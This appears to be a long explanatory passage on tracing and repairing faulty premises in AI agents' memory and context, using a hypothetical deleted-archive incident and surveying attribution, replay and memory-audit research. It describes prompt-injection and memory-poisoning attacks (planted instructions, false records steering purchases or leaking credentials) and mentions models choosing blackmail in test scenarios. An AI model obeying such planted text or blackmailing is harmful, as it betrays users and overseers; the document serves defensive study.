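Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, look for the step at which an agent's memory went wrong. They add recording statements to the memory software's source code, so that running the software produces a graph with two kinds of node. Variables are pieces of text, such as messages, stored notes and prompts. Operations turn some variables into others, such as a retrieval or a call to a language model. If the software stores a note after reading a page, the graph links the note to the page, so it contains the write record that most agents lack. But a company has to install the recording statements before the incident.

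The method searches for what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it made an error, everything upstream of it worked correctly, and correcting its output would have turned the failure into a success. The last condition assumes that every later operation then works perfectly. Deng and colleagues do not test it by rerunning the later operations, because that would require too many resources and one of them might fail for an unrelated reason.

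A language model searches for the fault by working through a list. The software starts the list with the question that the memory system got wrong and the original messages most similar to that question and its correct answer combined. The model takes the earliest item on the list, inspects the operations that used or produced it, and judges whether each one worked. If they all did, the model adds their relevant outputs to the list and takes the next earliest item. It stops when it finds a fault or reaches a step limit.

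Doyle's procedure instead works backwards from the contradiction to the assumptions. Searching forwards suits memory systems because many of their failures involve lost information. If the software leaves a customer's allergy out of a summary, nothing in the final answer leads back to the allergy, but someone who follows the original message forwards will reach the summary that omitted it.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on 160 failures from four memory systems, after members of their own team had identified the faulty operation in each. They compared it with giving a model the whole log at once, cut to fit, and with a variant that searches the text of all the operations by keyword instead of following links. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

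| Method | Named the faulty operation | Tokens per case | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 19 per cent | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| MemTrace, following links | 38 per cent | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| MemTrace, keyword search | 46 per cent | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

The keyword variant tends to pick late operations that contain words from the correct answer, which works well when the fault is late. On a system that only retrieves stored text, it was right in 88 per cent of cases and the link-following version in 66 per cent. On Mem0, a system that extracts notes from conversations and later updates them, more faults were early, and the link-following version did slightly better, with 59 per cent to the keyword variant's 55. The older GPT-4.1 mini scored below 15 per cent with all three methods.

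Both versions of MemTrace also receive the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. After the archive deletion, the company knows that the bucket held the only copy of the orders, which is probably enough. After a bad recommendation or a questionable refund, people may still disagree about what the agent should have done. Accuracy also depends on what else the investigator knows. GPT-5.4's score on three of the four systems rose from 44 to 54 per cent when Deng and colleagues told it which messages contained the evidence for the answer.

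A method that is wrong more than half the time can still help an engineer who has many failures to learn from. When Deng and colleagues used the method's diagnoses to rewrite Mem0's prompts, its score on a memory test rose from 59 to 67 per cent. Rewriting the prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 45. An investigator usually has only one incident, so there are no other diagnoses to offset a wrong one. Deng and colleagues want people to treat the diagnoses as "assistive evidence" and review them before drawing conclusions.

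Mem0 sometimes gave a note a new timestamp during an update without changing its content, so a stale note could look recent to anyone sorting an agent's notes by date.

### Scoring groups of passages

An investigator who has the context and output of a single call can use attribution scores to estimate which parts of the context mattered. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides a long context into passages of about 100 words. It tests a set of passages by giving a model only those passages and computing the probability that the model would produce the recorded output.

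One can remove one passage at a time and measure how far the output's probability falls, but this fails when the output is overdetermined, because the remaining passages keep the probability high. Testing each passage alone misses passages that produce the output only in combination. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, covers both situations. It is the average amount a passage raises the probability when passages are added one by one, taken over many random orders. Computing it is very slow on a long context.

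TracLLM saves time by scoring passages in groups. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants five suspects. The program halves the context repeatedly until it has eight groups of 25, scores each group, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits those into ten groups of 12 or 13, keeps five again, and continues until every group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 scores, compared with 200 if every passage were scored individually. The program runs the search once with each of three kinds of score (the effect of removing a group, the effect of the group alone, and a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest contributions) and gives each passage the highest score it received.

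### Using the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores each passage using a language model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces a new one. It runs the context and the recorded output through a model and averages the weights between the output and each passage.

A plain average works poorly for two reasons. Most of a passage's attention falls on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, so AttnTrace counts only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage. Passages that support the same output also share the attention between them, so each looks less important than it would alone, which is another case of overdetermination. AttnTrace deals with this by repeating the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the passages. When two passages support the same output, a sample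 will contain exactly one of them about three times as often as it contains both.

Both papers used the same six datasets, in which researchers had planted either malicious instructions or false statements, usually five per question. Each method flagged five passages. The table gives the share of those passages that were planted, with the range over three datasets, for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

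| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds per case | Planted false statements | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21 per cent | 182–464 | 24–34 per cent | 19–33 |
| Shapley value | 68–79 per cent | 418–1,043 | 71–82 per cent | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 94–98 per cent | 359–645 | 78–89 per cent | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99 per cent | 19–44 | 89–96 per cent | 6–9 |

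AttnTrace's most relevant test used an agent that works with health records. The attack planted three false records in the agent's memory, and the agent retrieved 50 records for each request. Across five versions of the attack, the five records that AttnTrace named as suspects included 94 to 100 per cent of the planted ones. Removing the five suspects cut the attack's success rate from 76–93 per cent to 2–7 per cent. TracLLM did about as well. Because only three records were planted, at least two of the five suspects were always wrongly named.

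Only someone with a model's weights can read its attention weights, so for closed commercial models Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. When GPT-5 had produced the output, the stand-in found 92 per cent of the passages with planted instructions.

These results are impressive, but the targets were easy. The standard planted instruction tells the model to give a particular answer to a particular question, so it contains the output almost word for word. On one dataset, comparing the meaning of each passage with the output found 61 per cent of the planted passages, and TracLLM found 77 per cent. An outdated wiki page written in good faith contains no command to the model and looks much like the accurate pages around it, and the model may have needed only one line of it. I also expect a stand-in model to be less reliable here, since almost any model reacts to a command to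 ignore its instructions, but models may differ in how much weight they give an old page.

### Revealing the history step by step

An agent's action usually follows many calls, so an investigator may want to score every item in the history. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal the log to a model one item at a time, in the original order, and after each item compute the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. An item's score is how much it raises that log-probability. They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring items by how much the action's probability falls without it and how well the sentence supports the action by itself.

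In one of their cases, a family finance assistant with a strong preference for frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The message that scored highest was an earlier one in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. The highest-scoring sentence in that message said that the laptop had helped the user earn $800. The agent had applied one good experience to a different purchase. Nothing in the message was false, so an investigator who searched only for untrue statements would have missed it.

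Qian and colleagues built eight such histories and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have led to each action. In 94 per cent of cases, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked. Eight histories is a very small test, and the people were judging what ought to have influenced the model, which may differ from what did.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the step-by-step score on 1,349 histories, each with one item labelled as the main cause. The score ranked that item first in 37 per cent of all the histories and in 34 per cent of those that ended in an unsafe action. Removing one item at a time did better on unsafe actions, at about 60 per cent in two of the three data sources, but worse on ordinary successful ones, at 37 per cent compared with 62 per cent for the step-by-step score. Removal had done very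 badly in the TracLLM tests, probably because those contexts held several planted passages, each enough to cause the output on its own. An investigator who doesn't know whether the cause has duplicates therefore can't tell in advance which score to trust.

### Asking about one part of an action

A single ranking also mixes up different reasons for the same action. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a booking because of a policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the booking number from the customer's first message. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) have the investigator state a question, such as which policy governed the action or where a value in it came from.

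Their method describes an alternative action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For the booking number, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that number. A small open model compares the real action with the alternative, and the method calculates how sensitive the comparison is to each word in the history, giving extra weight to words related to the question. Three small models each produce a ranking, and if their top items differ, a fourth selects from their leading candidates.

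The benchmark has 1,396 questions, of which Liu and colleagues used 1,041 for the main test. Their method found the correct source in 64.5 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the log and the question, in 60.4 per cent. The averages conceal large differences between types of question:

| Question | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9 per cent | 54.3 per cent |
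| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36.5 per cent | 67.7 per cent |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6 per cent | 22.2 per cent |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8 per cent | 98.8 per cent |

The weak result on values is a particular problem when tracing a premise to its origin. In 73 per cent of its errors on these questions, the method chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. In one example, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it twice, and the method identified the first use as the source. An investigator could reduce such errors by searching the log for the value's earliest appearance, which doesn't require a model.

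Even people find some of these questions hard. At least one of two reviewers flagged 17.6 per cent of the benchmark's questions because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers then had to agree on an answer.

### What each method would flag in the archive case

MemTrace would be most useful for its graph, which would link the note (M1) to the wiki page (D1) if recording was on when the agent stored the note. Its diagnosis might be less helpful. The search tool returned the page, the agent copied the claim accurately, and the memory tool returned the note, so all three operations arguably worked. MemTrace would probably flag either the step that stored the note without a source or the inference that the bucket was scratch (S). Both are worth fixing, but the false statement was already in the page when the agent read it.

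For the attribution scores, suppose the model always requests the deletion when it has the standing instruction (P1), the disk reading (T1) and at least one of the two false statements, and never otherwise. With 1 for certain deletion and 0 for none, the scores are:

| Text | Fall when removed | Probability with this text alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction, P1 | 1 | 0 | 5/12 |
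| Disk reading, T1 | 1 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Wiki page, D1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Memory entry, M1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

The page's Shapley value is so low because the page makes a difference only when it is added after the instruction and the reading but before the note, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders. The two true statements therefore score five times as high as the two false ones. A list of five suspects should still include all four, but an investigator who looked only at the top of the list would start with a correct disk reading.

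The ranking improves if the agent wrote "orders-archive is scratch" before the deletion and the investigator scores that sentence instead of the tool call. The instruction and the disk reading then drop to zero, and the page and the note each get a Shapley value of 1/2. As in de Kleer's system, the starting point matters. AttnTrace would probably also pick out the page and the note, but a plain list of buckets might attract attention too, because the deletion request repeats the bucket's name.

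The step-by-step score depends on the order in which the agent read the texts. Suppose it read a note and then a wiki page, and the probability of deletion rose from 1 per cent to 60 per cent after the note and to 66 per cent after the page. Measured as the increase in the natural log of the probability, the note's score is 4.1 and the page's is 0.1. If the agent had read the page first, the scores could have been reversed, even with the same two texts and the same deletion.

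Liu and colleagues' approach would treat the questions separately. It should identify the standing instruction as the policy that governed the deletion, and the first text to mention the bucket's name that morning as the source of the name, though it might pick a later text. The investigator mainly needs to know what established that the bucket was scratch storage, which would require a new template. Every question in the benchmark also has exactly one correct source, so the results don't show how the method would handle a question with two.

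These scores cover only texts in the log. The cause may also lie in the model's training. To test for this, Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest computing the probability of the output with no context. In the archive case, it would make more sense to remove only the page and the note, keeping the instruction, the disk reading and the list of buckets. If the deletion remained likely, the bucket's name might have been enough to prompt it.

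### What a high score permits an investigator to say

A high attribution score is evidence only that, with this model and this context, the text raised the likelihood of the recorded output more than most of the other texts did. If the investigator used a stand-in model, the result applies to the stand-in, and extending it to the agent's own model requires a further assumption.

The score doesn't indicate whether the text is true, as the disk reading shows, so someone has to check that separately. The shortlist saves the most work at this step. Checking five passages against the company's systems instead of 200 might take an hour rather than days, and it would separate the correct disk reading from the false page.

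A low score doesn't rule out a text either. The wiki page scores zero for removal in the archive case, but that is no reason to leave it uncorrected. Investigators should look for every text that makes the same claim as a high-scoring one, whatever its score, because duplicates mask each other's effect.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems if they all use the same stand-in, because they may share its mistakes. Benchmark percentages also don't transfer directly to an incident. The 60 per cent figure for removing one item comes from histories with a single labelled cause, and many of the unsafe histories contain an attack designed to be effective.

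The investigator of the deleted archive could fairly report that the note was in the agent's context, that it was false, and that it was among the texts most strongly associated with the agent's conclusion. The investigator would need to rerun the agent without the note before reporting that the agent would otherwise have kept the bucket.

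## Testing a suspected premise by removing it and running the agent again

To find out whether the storage agent needed its note, an investigator can take the note away and let the agent repeat the morning's work. The test has four steps:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to a moment before the suspected text entered the context.
2. Run the agent from that moment several times with nothing changed, and count how often it does the same harm.
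3. Restore the same moment, remove or correct one input, and run the agent several more times.
4. Compare the counts.

The agent must not touch the company's real storage during these runs. The investigator needs a copy in which orders-archive still exists, the disk is at 94 per cent, the wiki has its old page, and a deletion harms nobody.

The investigator has to restart the agent from a point before it repeated the note's claim. Just before the deletion, the context may already contain the agent's own sentence, "The wiki and my notes both list orders-archive as scratch," so removing only the note would leave its claim in the context. Restarting before the agent opened the note avoids this, but leaves more steps that can turn out differently by chance.

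Removing a text and correcting it test different things. Removing the note shows whether the agent would have deleted the bucket without it. If the investigator changes the note to "orders-archive holds customer orders", the agent reads a warning it didn't have during the incident, and it may well keep the bucket even though the wiki page still lists it as scratch. That result would show that a true note could have saved the orders, but not that the agent had relied on the false one.

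### Causes and coincidences in a transcript

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label assigned after reading a transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want anyone who blames an agent's behavior on something in its history to rerun the agent from a restored state, with only that part of the history changed. Doing so takes far more resources than reading the transcript.

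Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate the problem with ActBench, a collection of safety tests in which malicious text reaches an agent by different routes. In 84.9 per cent of the runs where the attack worked, the text had arrived in a response from an online service. We would expect about that figure even if the route made no difference, because 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks delivered the text that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

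The same mistake is easy to make with the storage agent. It may have read the wiki before every harmful deletion, but if it also reads the wiki before every harmless one, the pattern isn't evidence that the wiki caused the harm.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memory entries. One looked suspicious on several automatic measures, including the model's attention, but was harmless. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Only changing the routine-looking entry stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

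Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept an attribution method that takes less computation if someone had checked it against reruns on representative cases. Similarly, Pan and colleagues rerun agents in advance to learn which entries change the agents' behavior, then train a model to predict this for new entries without reruns.

### The original action as a placebo

One rerun without the note proves little, because agents often behave differently when nothing has changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and repeated each three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. The researchers had set the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make its output as predictable as possible.

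*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with this by including a control in every test. Its benchmark uses a simulated retailer whose agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. After an agent fails a task, another model reads the transcript and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, checking that every earlier tool result comes out identical. It then lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from the action it originally took. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

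As a placebo, Canale and Soulis replayed the agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps, and the agents succeeded in 27.7 per cent of runs. Without the placebo, they could have credited a useless correction with that recovery. In one case, a model proposed changing the amount of a refund. The agent failed all five runs with the new amount but succeeded in three of five with the original, so the correction had made things worse.

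A successful replacement doesn't identify the original mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an investigator could repair the run at either point. Making the storage agent list the bucket's contents before deleting it would probably save the orders even if both false statements stayed in place.

For a suspected premise, the placebo is a run in which the investigator restores and restarts the agent in the same way but leaves the premise in place. If the agent deletes the bucket in only three of 20 such runs, chance played a large part in the incident, or the restored state lacks something that was there that morning. Either way, the investigator would learn little if the agent kept the bucket after the note was removed.

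### An audit of a poisoned memory

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) use replay in *MemAudit* to find harmful entries in an agent's memory after harm has occurred. They tested their method against MINJA, an attack in which an outsider who can't edit the memory directly plants false records through ordinary conversations with the agent.

The method starts with a set of harmful outputs. For each one, it removes one retrieved memory entry at a time, runs the agent again, and calculates an influence score:

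influence of an entry = harm in the original output − harm in the output without the entry

Harm is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't, so an entry scores 1 when removing it prevents the harm and 0 when the harm recurs. The method adds up each entry's scores over all the harmful outputs.

The method also looks for entries that contradict others in the store. A small language model compares each entry with others on similar subjects and estimates how strongly they contradict each other. An entry that contradicts many of these gets a high inconsistency score. The method scales both scores, gives the influence score a weight of 0.6 and the inconsistency score 0.4, and removes the entries with the highest totals. It scores every entry before removing any, so removals can't affect the scores.

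Tan and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the agent answers multiple-choice questions using the five stored entries whose questions are worded most similarly. The planted entries teach it to shift the letter of its answer whenever a question contains the word "food". In the second, the agent shops in a simulated online store, and the planted entries steer it to a particular DenTek product when a customer wants a toothbrush. This attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the purchase.

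With GPT-4o as the agent's model, and planted entries making up 20 per cent of the store in the question task and 15 per cent in the shopping task, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| | Question task | Shopping task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 70.0 per cent | 83.3 per cent |
| After removing as many entries at random | 74.0 per cent | 87.3 per cent |
| After using the influence score alone | 32.0 per cent | 48.3 per cent |
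| After using the inconsistency score alone | 46.0 per cent | 47.2 per cent |
| After using both scores | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

With replay alone, a third to a half of the attacks still worked, so the consistency check contributed a lot. But the combined result depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.4 on the influence score, the attack still succeeded in 34 and 36 per cent of cases, and with a weight of 0.8 it succeeded in 29 and 31 per cent. A company with one incident has no set of labelled attacks to tune the weight on. For another model, DeepSeek, two of the paper's tables also give different results for the question task with the same share of planted entries, 10 per cent in one and 0 per cent in the other.

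The method stopped working when planted entries reached about a quarter of the store. On the question task, the attack's success rate after the audit was zero with 20 per cent of entries planted, but 60 per cent with 25 per cent planted. On the shopping task, the rate rose from zero with 15 per cent planted to 86.7 per cent, slightly higher than before the audit, with 24 per cent planted.

This is largely a problem of overdetermination. Suppose the agent retrieves five entries for a question and one is planted. Removing it prevents the wrong answer, so it scores 1. If two are planted and either is enough to cause the wrong answer, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so both score 0. In the shopping task, the software also searches the stored entries again after each removal, so another planted entry can replace the one removed. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that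 the inconsistency score also weakens because the planted entries agree with one another.

Duplication alone probably doesn't explain why the failure was so sudden. If the five entries were a random sample of a large store, then among samples with at least one planted entry, the share containing two or more would rise only modestly, from 39 per cent when a fifth of the store was planted to 48 per cent when a quarter was. Retrieval isn't random, though, because it tends to return planted entries with similar wording together. The two scores may also have failed together, but Tan and colleagues didn't test them separately at the higher levels, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

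### The deleted archive in 80 runs

The storage agent had only two false statements in its context, but they cause the same difficulty. Suppose the investigator restores the morning's state and runs the agent 20 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Deletions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 |
| Without the note, M1 | 17 |
| Without the wiki page, D1 | 18 |
| Without either | 1 |

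Removing the note alone made almost no difference, and removing the page alone made none, so an investigator who stopped there would wrongly clear both sources. Only the last row, where both were removed, shows that the agent needed at least one of them. The pair is a minimal hitting set of the dependency graph, so an investigator who had drawn the graph would have known to test removing both.

With the note removed and the page left in place, there were 17 deletions. There was only one when both were missing, which shows that the page was enough by itself. Comparing the 17 only with the 18 deletions in unchanged runs suggests just that the note was irrelevant. It therefore makes sense to remove all the suspected premises together and, if the harm stops, put them back one at a time.

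Adding texts back one at a time would miss a case in which the agent needed both the page and the note, so an investigator who doesn't know which pattern applies should try both kinds of test.

All these runs start from the morning of the deletion, when the note was already in memory. The investigator would have to restart from the earlier session to find out what would have happened if someone had corrected the page before the agent copied it. The agent would probably have stored a correct note, or none, and that one correction could have prevented the deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly distinguish the direct effect of what an agent reads at a given point from the total effect of an earlier event.

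### Dividing the effect between the page and the note

The Shapley value can also divide the measured effect between the two texts. It averages the effect of adding each text over both possible orders.

Starting with neither text, the deletion rate is 1 in 20, or 0.05. If the investigator adds the page first, the rate rises by 0.80 to 0.85, and adding the note then raises it by 0.05 to 0.90. If the note comes first, it raises the rate by 0.85 to 0.90, and the page adds nothing. The averages are:

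- note (M1): (0.05 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.45
- page (D1): (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40

Together they account for 0.85, the whole difference between having both texts and having neither.

Removing the note lowered the deletion rate by five percentage points, not the 45 that its share of 0.45 might suggest. The share is also not the probability that the note caused the deletion. The note's higher share doesn't make it more to blame, because the gap of 0.05 corresponds to one run out of 20, and the note got its claim from the page.

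The shares also depend on the number of copies. If the agent had four notes copied from the page, and any one of the five texts was enough, each would get a share of about 0.17. The page would look less important because the agent had copied its claim more times. A related problem, described in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), is that one step in calculating Shapley values for retrieved documents treats the documents as independent, although documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

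Even so, the shares are better than the results of single removals, which would give the note 0.05 and the page 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in a team of agents with overlapping roles, where one role scored 3 in the reference calculation but 0 when the researchers removed one agent at a time.

Reporting the overlap itself may be more informative. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a chatbot's conversation and varied two routes by which it could persist, the chatbot's memory and the user's next question. They ran all four combinations and calculated the interaction effect, which is the effect of both routes together minus the sum of their separate effects. The interaction was mostly negative or close to zero. They suggest overlap as one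 reason, since a second route adds little once the first has produced the error. For the archive, the interaction is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.80, about as strong an overlap as these deletion rates allow.

When an error has two routes, correcting each one can remove a mostly different part of the error. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues restored the correct memory, the correct conversation or both, three turns after planting the error. Correcting the conversation removed 27.5 per cent of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2 per cent, and correcting both removed 98.3 per cent. The separate figures add up to almost the joint one, so the effects of the two corrections overlapped little. In the archive case, by contrast, the separate removals achieved almost nothing.

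### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the investigator wants to detect. The table gives the approximate number needed in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. These figures hold if the agent deletes the bucket in 90 per cent of unchanged runs.

| Deletion rate after the removal | Runs in each condition |
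|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 70 per cent | 70 |
| 80 per cent | 220 |
| 85 per cent | 725 |

Five runs each would probably be enough to show that removing both texts matters, but 20 runs each can't establish that removing the note makes no difference. Deletions fell from 18 to 17, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the deletion rate to a rise of about 17 points.

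That range comes from a method suited to small samples. The usual textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If the agent had deleted the bucket in all 20 runs, that formula would give a margin of error of zero, although a true deletion rate of 85 per cent would produce the same result about one time in 26.

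The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of suspected texts. Shapley values for five texts require 32 combinations, or 640 runs at 20 runs each. Ten texts require 1,024 combinations and more than 20,000 runs. If the investigator instead tests 20 irrelevant texts one at a time at the 5 per cent level, one may appear to matter by chance, so any surprising result needs to be checked with a fresh set of runs.

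Programmers can search a long list more efficiently with delta debugging. *DDOR* (2026) describes this method as repeatedly testing parts of an input to isolate a small set that still produces the failure, but would not if any single item were removed. For the storage agent, it would return the standing instruction, the disk reading and one of the two false statements (the page or the note), and discard the other as unnecessary. The investigator would then have to remove the false statement it found and repeat the search until the agent no longer deleted the bucket.

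### When later steps turn out differently

An agent that restarts from an early step makes every later decision again, and any of those decisions might change the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool designed to handle this problem. The tool can make five kinds of change at a step in a recorded run: draw the agent's decision again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward from that step many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a margin of error.

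Even when nothing else is changed, resampling a decision makes the agent repeat all the decisions that follow, so a different outcome doesn't by itself identify the step that mattered. If the decisive mistake was at step 6, restarting at step 2 may prevent the harm simply because the agent gets another chance at step 6. Shah's tool therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still makes a detectable difference, since after that the agent is committed to the outcome.

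This rule finds decisions that the agent could easily have made differently. The storage agent deleted the bucket in 18 of 20 unchanged runs, so resampling its decisions would usually lead to the same deletion, and the rule might not select any step. To find the false statements, the investigator would need to edit the context or replace a tool result.

Shah also calculates Shapley values for steps that act together. In a synthetic test, harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Testing each step alone counted the same effect twice, because correcting either one prevented the harm. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah's tests used artificial models with known causes, and the demonstrations used simulated tools, so it is unclear how well the method works on a long incident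 with real tools.

In a changed run, the agent can also request data that the logs don't contain. Without the page and the note, the storage agent might list the contents of orders-archive. It never did so on the morning of the deletion, so there is no recorded result to return. If the investigator uses a copy of the bucket instead and that copy is empty, the agent may reasonably delete it, and the test will seem to show that the deletion didn't depend on the false statements.

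### Whether the replay matches the incident

Luan and colleagues reduce some of the variation by replaying the recorded model replies and tool results to the agents until they reach the step under test. In their experiments, this method reproduced the same failure 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they restarted the failed task from the beginning. The improvement was 26 percentage points when they could reuse at least nine steps, but only 10 when they could reuse two or three.

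Everything after the restart still depends on live services. In one replay, a Wikipedia request had succeeded in the original run but now failed with a rate-limit error. The storage agent's rerun could also differ from its original run if someone had corrected the wiki page since the deletion, or if the wiki search now ranked results differently.

Restored states can differ from the original in ways that are harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script so that only the environment could vary. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in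 the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Once they saved that position too, the differences disappeared.

An investigator therefore can't rely on agreement between reruns, and should compare an unchanged rerun with the original log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish, with any claim based on replay, a measured rate of agreement, which they call a replay certificate. They also found that the task's final grade was the same in every run, so comparing only the final results would not have revealed the problem.

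Whether a replay matches the original run depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, music, payments and so on. They first accepted a replay only if the printed output, database changes and test verdict all matched. With the original declared settings, 42 replays passed, and 68 passed when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. When they ignored the printed output, 66 and 70 passed, so the gap shrank from 26 to four. Most of the rejected replays had differed in login-expiry messages.

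Ignoring such messages is safe when a program is only repeating recorded code, but a live agent might react to them. Even a replay that passes every check can behave differently at the next step. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed under both settings and added the same request for a password-reset code to both replays. The databases then differed because the next random numbers were different in each replay. In another test, an old login still worked after a logout in one replay but not in the other.

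Replay is also harder because a company that rents a model usually can't keep an exact copy of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model and got the same reply in none of four comparisons, whereas a model on a server they controlled repeated all 34 of its replies exactly. An investigator can still use replay by comparing how often the agent takes the harmful action over many runs, instead of expecting identical text. But providers also change and withdraw models, as Canale and Soulis note. If the successor to the storage agent's model deleted the bucket in only two of 20 runs with nothing removed, it couldn't help explain the original deletion.

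### Removing a text without damaging the context

Deleting an entry can leave a gap that would never occur in normal use, such as a request to open a file with no result. The agent may then search again or stop with an error, and the investigator could mistake this for the effect of losing the entry's claim. A memory entry may also contain useful facts alongside the false one. Pan and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite the suspected entry to remove the harmful part and keep the rest. They discard the test if the rewrite keeps the harmful part or damages the useful facts.

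For the storage agent, the investigator could remove only the line about orders-archive and keep the rest of the memory file. In a control run, the investigator could instead remove a line about another bucket, which would show whether editing the file has an effect of its own.

Editing the agent's written reasoning is riskier. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models often chose blackmail. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself, from the same preceding text, had much larger effects. An investigator who wrote "I should check this bucket first" into the storage agent's reasoning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that doubt would have made no difference.

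Macar and colleagues also found that a model may restate an idea after they remove it, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. The storage agent might again conclude that the bucket is disposable from its name alone. That could explain the one deletion in the last 20 runs, so the investigator should read that run's transcript before treating the deletion as noise.

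## Correcting the memory once a premise has been found at fault

The investigator of the archive deletion now knows that the wiki page (D1) and the memory entry (M1) were both false. Someone still has to change what the agent will read next time, preferably without losing the accurate notes.

In Doyle's TMS, the justifications that led to the culprit also determine what else has to change. Suppose the company withdraws the whole wiki page. If the page was the only reason to believe that orders-archive is scratch, that belief goes out, and so does the plan to delete the bucket. The page also lists the bucket tmp-exports as scratch, but so does a tag on that bucket, so the belief about tmp-exports stays in, with the tag as its support. The disk reading never depended on the page, so the TMS doesn't change it.

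A withdrawn belief can also come back. If the report that the bucket held the only copy of the orders (F) turned out to be about a different bucket, the page's claim would return, along with everything derived from it. Until then, the nogood prevents the claim from being believed again.

An ordinary memory directory does none of this. Each note is a file, and deleting it changes nothing else and leaves no record of why it was deleted.

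### Withdrawals made in a bad order

A program can also end up with fewer beliefs than its evidence supports because of the order in which the evidence arrived. Johnson and Shapiro, in *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration* (2005), adapt an old example about Cleopatra's children. A program believes that she had a son and that she had a daughter. A better source then reports that she had no children, so the program drops both beliefs. An even better source reports that she had at least one child, so the program drops "no children". It now believes only that she had at least one child, although it no longer has a reason to reject the son or the daughter. If the last two reports had arrived in the opposite order, the program would have kept its beliefs about the son and the daughter and rejected "no children".

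Johnson and Shapiro's remedy, reconsideration, requires the program to keep every belief it withdraws, along with the nogoods, which are sets of beliefs that contradict each other when held together. When the program withdraws another belief, it reexamines the withdrawn beliefs that shared a nogood with that one, starting with the most preferred. It restores a belief if doing so causes no contradiction, or only contradictions that it can remove by giving up less preferred beliefs. The program ends up with the beliefs it would have chosen if all the information had arrived at once. The method needs a ranking that picks out a single least preferred belief in each nogood. For simplicity, they assume a complete ranking of all beliefs, which they admit is unrealistic.

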